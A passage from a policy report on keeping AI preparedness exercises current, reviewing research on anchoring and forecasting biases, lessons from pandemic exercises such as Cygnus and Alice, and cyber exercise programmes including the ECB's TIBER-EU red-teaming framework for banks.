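Exercises and written scenarios also ask people to picture events, which can make the events seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning, just before the vote. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did, though neither had learned anything new about the candidates.

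Imagining an event can also change what people do. For *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) visited homeowners in Arizona to talk about cable television. Some heard about its advantages, and others heard the same advantages while imagining themselves enjoying them. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47% of those who had imagined it subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. The difference would surely be smaller for a ministry's budget, because buying cable television is an easy decision with little at stake. Still, the result gives reason to think that participants leave a vivid exercise readier for the event they rehearsed, whether or not it has become more likely.

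Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking when its dangers are hard to imagine or do not come to mind. An exercise built on last year's AI systems makes last year's failures easy to imagine but may leave newer dangers no easier to imagine than before.

A story's details can also lead people to ignore better evidence. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, people judged how likely a man was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. When they knew only that he came from a group with 70% engineers, they correctly said 70%. When they also read a short description of him that contained nothing relevant to his job, they said 50%, whether the group had 70% or 30% engineers. A planner who adds a vivid description of a hacker to a scenario may similarly lead participants to ignore statistics given earlier.

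Most scenarios have several steps, and people overestimate the chance that all of them will happen. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles than on drawing one from a bag with 50%. The run of seven has a probability of 0.9^7, or 48%. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to anchoring on the 90%. People also underestimate the chance of events that can happen in many ways. In the same experiment, they preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red, although that bet has a 52% chance of winning.

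Both errors matter for AI exercises. If a scenario has six steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 26% chance (0.8^6), but participants who find each step reasonable will probably think it much more likely. They will also tend to underestimate the chance that an AI emergency happens in one of the many other ways. A single detailed scenario can therefore make people too confident about how an emergency will unfold and not worried enough about emergencies in general.

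Outside such tasks, stories have a modest average effect on beliefs. In Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis of narrative persuasion (2016), the correlation between reading or watching a narrative and holding beliefs that agree with it was about 0.17. An effect of that size would hardly justify worrying about one afternoon's scenario. An exercise might have a larger effect, however, because it usually has official backing and asks people to act within the story, which most of the narratives in that literature did not.

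### Several scenarios instead of one

Planners often write two or three scenarios, hoping that participants will keep a wider range of possibilities in mind. The ranges people give on their own tend to be too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman report that when researchers ask for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value typically falls outside the range for about 30% of questions. They attribute this partly to anchoring, since people start from a best estimate and do not move far enough from it in either direction. Rewarding people for well-judged ranges does not solve the problem.

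The evidence that several scenarios widen these ranges is mixed. Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reported that people gave wider ranges after working through scenarios. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) found that scenarios did not raise or lower experts' confidence overall. Instead, experts became more favourable to an investment just after evaluating it in a scenario where it proved useful, and less favourable just after evaluating it in one where it failed.

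The second result deserves more weight here because its participants resemble the people who attend exercises. It suggests that each scenario shifts judgements in its own direction, and that working through several does not necessarily make people less confident. If so, two scenarios that share an assumption about AI capabilities would not protect against that assumption being wrong. If planners want participants to take seriously the possibility that AI can do far more than it can today, at least one scenario has to include that possibility, and participants have to make decisions in that scenario too.

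### Exponential growth bias

The time horizons that METR measures have grown by repeated doubling, and people are bad at extending such series. In a simple version of the problem, Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320, presumably because the students multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed too low for the rest.

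Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people series such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for the value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so continuing the pattern gives roughly 22,000. With series like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve the estimates, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

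*Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments with Americans in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants tended to think that case numbers were growing in a straight line. Instructions to avoid this mistake raised their estimates of the growth and their support for social distancing. This looks more hopeful than the result from 1975, but the two studies measured different things, and it is easier to move people's estimates in the right direction than to get them to extrapolate accurately. Support for a policy in a survey is also only weak evidence of what an official would do.

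When people project AI progress linearly, their error grows with the lead time. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 5.3 hours, and METR's doubling time is 130.8 days. An official who expects the horizon to gain another 5.3 hours every 131 days will predict about 20 hours after a year and 28 hours after 18 months, while the trend gives 37 and 97. If a briefing states only the doubling time, participants have to do a calculation that most people get wrong. Planners should therefore do it for them and print the projected level for the date of the exercise and for a year afterwards.

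### Remedies that researchers have tested

Warning people about anchoring does not seem to reduce it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, review earlier experiments in which researchers told people about the effect, and even which way the number would bias their estimates, without reducing it. In *Anchor effects in appraisals* (2020), anchoring persisted among property students even after a course that covered it. These results suggest that planners should not rely on a line in a briefing saying that its figures may be out of date, although it is the easiest safeguard to add.

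Asking people why the anchor might be wrong works better. Mussweiler and colleagues tried this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel with a dent and asked what the car was worth. He told some of the experts that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and told the others about 5,000. He asked half of the experts for arguments against his figure before they gave their own. The gap between the valuations of those who heard the low figure and those who heard the high one was smaller among experts who had given such arguments than among those who had not.

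A second experiment by the same researchers found that the effects of the anchor and of listing arguments add up. Listing arguments pushes an estimate away from the anchor, but the anchor's pull remains. If the figure in the briefing is still right, listing arguments could push people away from the truth. That risk is small for a year-old measure of AI success on a task, which is unlikely to still be right, and larger for a measure that changes little, such as how quickly hospitals replace software.

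Chapman and Johnson used a narrower question. In the apartment experiment, they asked some students which feature of the two apartments differed most, others which was most similar, and others which was in between. Only the students who looked for the difference showed no reliable anchoring. The experiment had just 24 students and the statistical test comparing the groups was marginal, but further experiments in the same paper, including some with purely random anchors, produced results in the same direction. Facilitators could easily adapt this question by asking participants to name the most important ways in which current AI systems differ from those in the scenario. Participants would need only recent news to answer, not knowledge of how anchoring works.

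Changing the form of the question can also help people express how unsure they are. In another test, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of falling beyond. The truth fell beyond them 24% of the time, so the group was much too confident. A second group was given the same values and asked for the odds on each. Its average estimate was 34%, and the actual rate was 26%, so it was too cautious but closer. For an exercise, this suggests asking "how likely is it that agents complete more than 60% of these projects by next June?" before asking anyone for a range. The threshold can itself become an anchor, so it is worth using several, with at least one well above the current best score.

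### What the experiments leave open

Many of these studies included students, and in most of them people gave one number a few minutes after seeing another. Exercise participants are often senior, work in groups, and meet the capability assumption in many forms, including the plot, the injects and the facilitator's answers. A group might correct an outdated figure because one member has read the news, or settle on it because the chair repeats it.

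The larger gap between these experiments and practice is time. Mussweiler (2001) found that an anchor could still affect judgements a week after people considered it, which is a long delay for a laboratory study. But an agency may use a lesson a year after an exercise, when its staff have read much else about AI. Field trials of staff training follow people for months, but they test whether workers keep a skill, not whether they drop a wrong belief.

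The laboratory results are also hard to apply to AI because last year's success rate, unlike a random number from a wheel, carries information. Any influence the random number has is an error, but a sensible person who knew nothing newer would use last year's rate. To show that an exercise anchors people, researchers would have to give everyone the same current evidence first and then see whether the old figure still made a difference.

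None of the experiments described here did this with a preparedness exercise about AI, but most of the materials for such a trial exist. Researchers could use the labour ministry's scenario from the start of this report, in an hour-long format like that of Australia's National AI Centre. They would recruit officials into teams of five and randomly assign each team to one of four versions.

| Version | What participants receive | What the comparison would measure |
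|---|---|---|
| Old figure | A success rate of 2.5%, with its date | Whether an outdated assumption sticks |
| Current figure | The same scenario with 41.3% | The baseline for the old figure |
| Old figure and question | As in the first version, but before leaving, everyone writes down two ways in which current agents differ from those in the briefing | Whether the laboratory remedy works in an exercise |
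| No figure | The same scenario without a success rate | Whether any number is worse than none |

Three months later, all participants would read the same page of up-to-date results and then work alone. They would estimate the best score a year ahead and give odds for a few thresholds. They would also respond to a new inject about falling freelance incomes by choosing when to start income support and how much to spend on it. Evaluators who did not know which version each participant had attended would score these decisions. If participants who had seen the old figure estimated 55% and those who had seen the current one estimated 65%, the anchoring index would be 10/38.8, or about 26%.

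The trial would need more people than a laboratory study, because after three months and a correction the effect is likely to be much smaller than the average in the meta-analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers need about 175 people in each group. Because team members influence one another's answers, a moderate correlation of 0.1 within teams would raise that number to about 245, or 49 teams for each version and nearly 1,000 people in all. A cheaper first trial could run the scenario online with about 700 individuals, but it would leave out the group discussion.

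Some participants would spend three months with a picture of AI that the researchers knew was out of date. That is acceptable only if they have agreed to join a study that may use outdated material, are not on call for a real event of the same kind, and receive a proper correction at the end. In judging the results, participants' decisions matter more than their estimates. If the groups gave different estimates but chose the same date for income support, planners could worry less about the success rate in the briefing and spend the time on the order of events in the scenario.

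## Reviews after the event: pandemic exercises and the pandemics that followed

Health agencies have already been through a rough version of such a trial, though it was unplanned and had no control group. They rehearsed for a pandemic from the early 2000s, then faced a comparatively mild one in 2009 and a catastrophic one from 2020. Neither was the pandemic most agencies had rehearsed. Reviewers have since compared the exercises with the events, and in the UK they had legal powers to demand documents.

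### How health agencies build and evaluate exercises

After 2001 the US government funded state and local health departments to prepare for bioterrorism and other emergencies, and exercises became much more common. Between 2003 and 2006 researchers from RAND, a US policy research organisation, and their partners ran 31 tabletop exercises with health departments in 13 states. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, describe sessions of two to eight hours with 5 to 44 participants. A typical exercise opened with one or more unexplained cases of illness, and the health department had to work out what was happening and whom to tell. Some exercises then moved forward by days or weeks, to when hospitals were filling up.

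The facilitator's role depended on the purpose of the exercise. In training, a facilitator can stop the discussion and help the group rethink a bad decision, but in an evaluation that help would spoil the result, because the evaluators want to know what the group would have done alone.

Sixteen of the 31 exercises used smallpox, which no longer circulates but was feared by planners as a weapon. The others used botulism, pandemic influenza, plague, anthrax or an invented disease. Nearly all the departments struggled with the same problems, whichever disease they faced. Many had no quick way to reach doctors outside hospitals. Staff were often unsure who should collect samples and take them to the laboratory, and in a few places police officers learned during the exercise that transport was their job. Plans for extra hospital beds proved inadequate under mild questioning, usually because there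 were too few staff. One participant had tents and beds, but said "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them".

This suggests that some of the lessons depend little on the threat, which is encouraging for anyone worried about outdated scenarios. Dausey and colleagues therefore advise planners to agree on a few issues that matter locally before writing a scenario that raises them. For one set of influenza exercises, local officials chose disease surveillance, hospital capacity, antiviral drugs and measures such as closing schools, and the designers wrote the scenario to raise each in turn. Every discussion had a time limit and ended in a decision.

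The researchers also warned that small errors, such as an outdated hospital name or a disease that develops at the wrong speed, distract participants and damage the exercise's credibility. A scenario that features a superseded AI model probably has the same effect on participants who follow AI.

Evaluation was the weak part because nobody had agreed what good performance looked like, so the evidence was mainly participants' opinions and facilitators' notes. The researchers thought that departments did better in the later years, but they could not be sure because they never exercised the same department twice. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (Dausey and Moore, 2014) reports on 12 influenza exercises that used RAND's "Day After" method, with 558 participants from 14 countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. In the exercises where participants were asked, between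 82% and 100% planned to use what they had learned, but only 50% to 77% agreed that the exercise had identified important gaps. Participants can therefore find an exercise useful even if it misses the problems it was meant to find.

*PanStop* (Moturi, Horton and colleagues, 2018) reviews the ten PanStop exercises that WHO's Western Pacific office held between 2007 and 2018. All ten rehearsed rapid containment, an attempt to stop a new influenza virus where it first appears by giving antiviral drugs to everyone in a zone around the first cases and restricting movement. In most of them, participants received news by email and telephone and actually carried out tasks such as listing cases or calculating doses, while the drugs stayed in a warehouse in Singapore. Outside experts compared what participants did with the exercise's objectives and published a report.

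PanStop provides one clear example of a lesson that staff acted on. In 2014 the regional office found that it needed better plans for activating its emergency operations centre. Staff improved the plans and tested them successfully in the 2015 exercise. Few other exercises in this literature have such a follow-up, and even this one shows only that the plans worked in another exercise.

### Exercises that stopped too early

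In the second half of 2008, shortly before the 2009 influenza pandemic, Hanvoravongchai, Adisasmito and colleagues reviewed documents and interviewed officials in Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam for *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* (2010). All six had national plans and had run exercises, mostly tabletops. Thailand had held at least one exercise in every province, and Indonesia had staged a full-scale exercise in Bali, the first of its kind in the world. In all six countries, most exercises dealt with early containment and neglected the later phases of a pandemic.

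Except in Taiwan, officials expected a bird flu virus to start spreading between people inside their own country. Health workers therefore watched for patients who had been near poultry, and public campaigns used a chicken as a mascot. Foreign donors paid for almost all of this work in Laos and Cambodia, and the researchers suspect the donors mainly wanted to stop bird flu at its source. WHO's numbered pandemic phases may also have encouraged countries to prepare for the early phases first.

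The 2009 H1N1 pandemic virus was first detected in North America and spread from person to person without poultry. Hanvoravongchai and colleagues judged that the poultry-based detection system was unlikely to catch it, and recommended exercises set in phase 6, the highest on WHO's scale. The countries other than Taiwan had enough antiviral drugs for 1% of their people or fewer, and no clear policy on who should get them. Officials had never rehearsed the third month of a pandemic, which would probably have shown them both problems.

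Countries that had taken part in joint exercises told Dausey and Moore that these had improved their response in 2009. But seven of the ten PanStop exercises took place after 2009, and they still rehearsed containment. WHO chose this because early containment might prevent a pandemic altogether. As a result, participants got no practice in responding once containment had failed. AI exercises can have the same fault if they end when the company switches off the model or when the government holds its first emergency meeting.

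### Exercise Cygnus and Exercise Alice

Britain ran two exercises in 2016 that have received far more scrutiny. In February, officials in London took part in Exercise Alice, which concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease. The scenario grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. In October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which covered pandemic influenza and lasted three days. Its scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

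*Module 1 report*, from the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. Officials believed they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, an idea they expressed as "ready for flu, ready for anything". When Covid-19 arrived, the government abandoned the strategy almost at once.

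Besides choosing the wrong virus, the strategy mistakenly assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through the UK, so it aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Because Cygnus opened in week seven of its simulated pandemic, participants could not test whether they could stop or slow the virus at the start. South Korea and Taiwan, which had fought MERS and SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome, another coronavirus disease), worked on the assumption that they could halt such an outbreak.

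England had a programme for tracing and isolating people with dangerous infections, but only for small outbreaks. Its four centres for airborne diseases normally had eight beds between them. Neither this programme nor the strategy for a huge influenza outbreak suited Covid-19. According to Hallett, nobody at the health department or at Public Health England, the public health agency, looked at exercises Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the UK might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

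Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the Covid-19 pandemic began, told the Inquiry that the assumption about spread was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza. He had an interest in saying so, because he had inherited the strategy in 2018 and left it unchanged, but his argument still seems right. An influenza exercise that began with the first ten cases would have raised questions about testing, isolation and borders, most of which a coronavirus exercise that began in week seven would have missed.

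Officials also failed to act on much of what the exercises did reveal. Participants in Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons, and 14 of them were still incomplete in June 2020. The board that ministers set up to act on them did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. Hallett found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. The health department never assigned the 12 actions from Alice to anyone. It left several incomplete, including a briefing paper on South Korea's MERS outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have done much of the work, did not learn until the autumn of 2022 that Alice had taken place.

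### Three exercises in 2019

The exercises held just before Covid-19 used scenarios that varied in accuracy, so they can be compared. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In its scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The department's draft after-action report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, and too little money and domestic capacity to make protective equipment.

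The same kinds of shortages and confusion occurred in the real pandemic within months. Simulating influenza rather than a coronavirus did little harm here, because a mask shortage is much the same problem with either virus. Officials had only about three months between the draft report and the first US cases, so it isn't quite fair to say they ignored the lessons.

Event 201 had a more accurate scenario, in which a new coronavirus passed from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held the exercise in New York on 18 October 2019, with leaders from business, government and public health as players. The organisers called for governments and companies to cooperate more closely on matters such as medical supplies, travel and false information. Nobody could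 have arranged that in the ten weeks before news of the Wuhan outbreak emerged, and most of the players would not have been responsible for running a country's testing or buying its masks.

The South Korean exercise was smaller and more technical. On 17 December 2019, two dozen infectious disease specialists worked through a scenario in which a family caught pneumonia after a trip to China and infected colleagues and medical workers. According to a Reuters report carried by RNZ (2020), the specialists developed testing techniques and a step-by-step procedure for finding the pathogen and its origin, and officials used both from 20 January, when the first suspected patient appeared. In the Taipei Times (2020) version of the report, Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, called the scenario's similarity to the real outbreak "blind luck" but said that the exercise had helped.

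The scenario's coronavirus and trip to China matched the real outbreak by luck, but the procedure worked because the team had designed it for a disease they could not name. Since 2018 Korean laboratory staff had sorted unknown diseases into five groups by symptoms and prepared tests that would rule out the known causes in each group. The procedure would have been useful for many other new viruses.

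The exercise explains at most part of the Korean response. It took place 34 days before the first suspected patient, which was enough time to adapt a laboratory procedure but not to build a testing system. Korea already had a testing system because, after its 2015 MERS outbreak, it had linked public and private laboratories so that testing could expand quickly. It had also added isolation beds. Most of the evidence that the exercise helped comes from people who ran it. Still, the right staff rehearsed a task they would have to do, and the capacity to carry it out was in place.

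### Narrow scenarios and ignored lessons

These cases show two faults that need different remedies. A scenario is too narrow when participants never face a decision that the real event will require. A lesson is ignored when participants found the problem but their organisation did not fix it. The after-action report usually shows which fault occurred, because it mentions the problem only if participants found it. The table applies this test to problems that Hallett describes in the UK.

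| Problem in early 2020 | What exercises had covered | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Social care could not absorb extra patients | Cygnus participants identified the problem, and the work was incomplete in June 2020 | Ignored lesson |
| No plan for quarantining large numbers of people | Alice participants asked for a comparison of quarantine and self-isolation, which nobody completed | Ignored lesson |
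| Local shortages of protective equipment | Participants raised it in several exercises | Mostly an ignored lesson |
| Testing and tracing worked only for small outbreaks | No exercise rehearsed mass testing, but Alice participants asked for a plan to expand MERS testing | Both |
| No guidelines for a lockdown | No exercise rehearsed one, though a ministerial committee asked in 2017 for work on stronger measures | Both |
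| Little planning for vulnerable people | Experts found no mention of their particular needs in material from 12 exercises | Narrow scenario |

Better scenarios would not have helped with the first two rows. The social care problem did not depend on the virus, and Alice had the right family of virus four years early. Together, Alice and Cygnus suggest that an accurate scenario is not enough to prepare a country and not always necessary. But some important rows would have stayed blank however diligently officials had worked through their action lists, because nobody had rehearsed the situations that would have filled them. A narrow scenario is also harder to notice afterwards, because an agency that has completed every action from the exercise will look well prepared.

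To counter narrow scenarios, the Inquiry recommends a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves over a number of years, and a "red team" of outside experts to challenge the planning. So that lessons are not ignored, it recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, stating which body will do what. Hallett also endorses a suggestion by Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, that important strategies should carry an expiry date. The 2011 strategy had no expiry date, and when officials noted in 2018 and again a year later that it needed a "refresh", they had only minor changes in mind.

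The Cabinet Office's public online dashboard, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), tracks what has happened to each recommendation. A dashboard like this would have revealed the 12 unassigned actions from Exercise Alice, but it could not have shown that mass testing was missing from every exercise.

### Disease X and planning by route of transmission

WHO had begun to address narrow scenarios before Covid-19. In 2018 it added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases for research, as a placeholder for a pathogen not yet known to cause disease in people. The aim is to develop tools that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as adaptable vaccine technology or a quick way to design a test. Korea's procedure for unknown diseases follows the same reasoning.

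A placeholder is less useful in an exercise, because participants cannot decide whether to close schools until they know something about how the disease spreads and whom it harms. Planning by route of transmission gives them more of that information. WHO's Preparedness and Resilience for Emerging Threats (PRET) initiative, launched in 2023, asks countries to prepare for groups of pathogens that spread in the same way. Its first module covers respiratory pathogens, including influenza viruses and coronaviruses, on the reasoning that they require largely the same actions.

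WHO also wrote a tabletop exercise to go with the module. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (Chugh, Akande and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in the Cook Islands, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mongolia, with 21 to 57 participants each. The basic scenario has four stages: a new virus on another continent, the first cases at home, the spread of false information, and overwhelmed hospitals. Participants therefore reach the later phases that the six Asian countries had neglected.

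The Cook Islands had reported no Covid-19 cases until February 2022, when vaccines were already available, so its planners wrote a scenario in which the virus arrived before any vaccine. Otherwise, participants might well have planned for a repeat of their own unusual pandemic. They still used what they had learned from Covid-19, for example that public information has to reach people with unreliable internet access.

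Yet all four countries used an influenza virus, though the Cook Islands used one from cats. The exercise therefore tested general plans for respiratory disease only against the disease planners had always used. Participants in Costa Rica and Lebanon found that the roles of responding people and organizations were unclear, a problem US health departments had met twenty years earlier with smallpox. Chugh and colleagues rely mainly on evaluation forms and open comments, so their report cannot show whether the new approach prepares a country better for a different virus.

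Funding may partly explain the focus on influenza. WHO's *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (2025) describes a multi-country exercise that dealt with a new influenza outbreak and had support from a WHO programme specifically for pandemic influenza. Donors probably influenced the 2008 bird flu exercises in a similar way.

### The newest large exercises

Organisers of the largest recent exercises have moved away from influenza. WHO's Exercise Polaris, in April 2025, used a fictional virus and involved more than 15 countries. According to WHO (2025), it was the first test of the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework for coordinating emergency staff across borders. Polaris II, on 22 and 23 April 2026, involved 26 countries and territories and about 600 experts. EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* reports that it used a fictional bacterium.

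Changing the type of pathogen each year is an easy safeguard. Countries that attend both exercises have to use the same coordination arrangements against a virus and then a bacterium, which would need some different treatments. They can then notice which parts of their plans assume one or the other.

The UK's Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, departed further from Cygnus. Its pathogen was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), lists exercise days on 18 September (emergence), 9 October (containment) and 30 October (mitigation), with a fourth phase on recovery to follow in 2026. Participants therefore started with the disease's emergence, unlike those in Cygnus, and had time to think between phases.

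Ministers expect the lessons to apply to other diseases and other routes of transmission. That is plausible for lessons about coordination between departments, but less so for lessons about, say, which protective equipment to buy. A single scenario isn't enough to show whether the lessons apply more widely.

The plans have changed along with the exercises. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, replaces the 2011 influenza strategy and uses early findings from Pegasus. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes response plans for different routes of transmission, starting with the respiratory route. According to the trade publication National Health Executive, the government will also draft a bill to give ministers legal options for different pathogens, which they lacked when the government improvised a lockdown in 2020.

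Follow-up is slower. The government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that it would publish the findings in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the Inquiry's three months ran from the last autumn exercise day, the report would have been due by the end of January. The government can answer that the recovery phase had yet to take place and that it used the interim findings within five months. Even so, local officials who took part in September 2025 will have waited more than a year for the full findings.

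### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pandemic planners had the scale of the disaster roughly right, but they were wrong about what kind of disease it would be, where it would start and what anyone could do about it. The 2011 strategy allowed for half the population falling ill and 2.5% of those dying, which comes to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The Cygnus scenario had 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, and by July 2022 more than 200,000 UK death certificates had mentioned Covid-19. The Cygnus figure and the real toll are not strictly comparable, because the real deaths came over more than two years, despite lockdowns and then vaccines.

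The main limit on what AI planners can take from the pandemic record is that, although pathogens mutate, sometimes dangerously, influenza did not grow steadily more capable along a measured trend while the UK left its strategy unchanged. The parts of the strategy that went out of date concerned the response. The strategy took no account of the MERS and Ebola outbreaks, and Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that the government should have updated it as diagnostic technology and the use of data advanced. The response side of an AI exercise can also go out of date, while the threat itself changes.

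The intervals that suit pandemic exercises are therefore far too long for updating assumptions about AI. Hallett's minimum is one national exercise every three years. Over three years, METR's time horizon would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months and more than 300-fold if it doubled every 130.8 days. Neither trend can be assumed to hold that long, but a capability figure from one exercise would be badly out of date by the next.

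Planning by route of transmission can help AI planners cover more kinds of threat. A hospital could rehearse losing its patient records to an AI agent that came in through a supplier, without naming the model. It would still have to decide how fast the agent works and how many hospitals it can attack at once, because the route determines neither. An attacker with an AI system can also study a country's defences, which a pathogen does not do. The two threats may also merge, as in a RAND exercise scenario about a virus made with AI.

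Lessons about the organisations involved last longest. In 2016, participants in Cygnus identified a weakness in social care that did not depend on the virus and has outlasted the pandemic. Nuffield Trust's *Better prepared perhaps, but no more resilient* (2026) argues that another pandemic would expose the same lack of resilience.

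## Programme records: how cyber exercises are kept current

Cyber exercises would go out of date even if AI stopped advancing, because hackers study defences and work around them. Exercise organisers have had two decades to learn how to replace old material, and their programmes show how long this takes, what it costs and which parts of a scenario need replacing most often.

### Large exercises on a fixed cycle

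The best-known cyber exercises run every year or two. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, holds Cyber Storm about every two years. Government agencies and companies take part from their own offices, receiving injects about a simulated attack and responding much as they would to a real one. GridEx does the same for the North American electricity industry, also every two years. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has organised Cyber Europe since 2010 for IT security, business continuity and crisis management teams. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs Locked Shields every year. National teams defend simulated networks against attack while their colleagues practise making decisions and communicating with other countries.

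Organisers usually refresh cyber exercises by writing a new story for each edition. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the stories in Cyber Europe and Locked Shields resemble a recent real crisis or attack campaign. Participants find such stories easy to believe, but they rehearse a situation that defenders have already faced.

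Large exercises are slow to change. Planning for Cyber Storm has taken about 18 months. At the UK AI Security Institute's latest doubling time of 4.7 months, AI's time horizon on cyber tasks would grow about 14-fold in that time. The actual lag is shorter than 18 months because planners can fill in technical details late. AI progress is also fairly unlikely to invalidate the decisions they must make early, such as which industry the attack hits. The risk comes from assumptions that planners make early without noticing, such as that attackers can deal with only a few targets at once.

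Taiwan's annual military exercise, Han Kuang, shows that adding one new difficulty is an easier way to refresh a recurring exercise. *Taiwan launches major war games to test command flexibility* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the organisers limited internet access for the first time. The government slowed mobile connections to simulate the disruption that an invasion or a natural disaster might cause. This kind of addition stays useful because it specifies an effect and leaves the cause open. People with a slow phone face the same problem whether someone has cut an undersea cable or an AI agent has disabled a network.

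However, the test was gentle. In *Taiwan's internet blackout drill tests cyberattack readiness*, Yip (2026) noted that the public showed little urgency and that the drill left out southern and eastern Taiwan, which are critical for military and industrial infrastructure.

### Ready-made packages

Most organisations cannot spend 18 months on an exercise, so CISA publishes Tabletop Exercise Packages. Each contains a scenario, discussion questions and templates for the planning documents and the after-action report. A small water company can download one, put in its own names and systems, and run the exercise in an afternoon.

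The packages also depend on their users to keep saved copies up to date. When CISA revises the version on its website, the copy that a water company saved two years ago doesn't change. The company can edit the scenario, but an organisation that needs a ready-made exercise is unlikely to employ someone who knows which of the scenario's assumptions about AI are out of date. The discussion questions, such as who has the authority to disconnect the pumps, should stay valid for longer.

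### A threat-led test, step by step

Large European banks use TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a European Central Bank (ECB) framework that produces a new scenario for each organisation. A red team is a group of security specialists who attack an organisation with its permission. According to the ECB's (2025) guide for the banks it supervises, the testers imitate the methods of real attackers whom intelligence identifies as a genuine threat, and they do so on the systems the bank is using at the time of the test.

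The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. Article 26, available in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test on live systems at least every three years, although the authorities may ask a firm to test more or less often. The detailed rules, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, cover systemically important banks, the largest insurers, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify a test.

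The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) covers the firm first and its attackers later. The firm lists the functions it could not do without, usually no more than ten, and the computer systems that support them. For each system it sets at least one "flag", a target that the testers will try to reach, such as the ability to alter payment records. A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret, including from the firm's own defenders, called the blue team.

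An outside intelligence company then studies the firm as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, revealing posts by employees and software with known weaknesses. It also works out who might attack the firm, and why. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) asks the company to rank possible attackers by intent and capability, and to explain why it has excluded others. In the ECB's invented example, a hacking group working for a hostile state has put a neighbouring country's payment processor out of action for two weeks and now has orders to look for a way into European payment firms.

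The intelligence company uses this material to draft a list of scenarios, generally at least six, and the head of the control team chooses three or more. At least one must involve a service outage, one data tampering, and one a leak of confidential information. The red team turns the chosen scenarios into a test plan and then attacks for at least 12 weeks.

The test plan can change during a test. If the defenders block one route, the testers look for another, and the intelligence company can keep sending them new information. The control team and a test manager who works for the authority must approve any changes to the plan. The ECB can be more flexible than FEMA about late changes because it doesn't grade firms against a fixed script, and its tests have no pass or fail result.

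Afterwards the red team and the blue team each write a report, and the two teams go through the attack together step by step. They then hold what the ECB calls a purple teaming exercise, in which they discuss or try out other attacks and responses. Finally, the firm writes a remediation plan, which states who will fix each weakness, by when, and what could happen if nobody does.

| Stage | Time the ECB allows | What can still change |
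|---|---|---|
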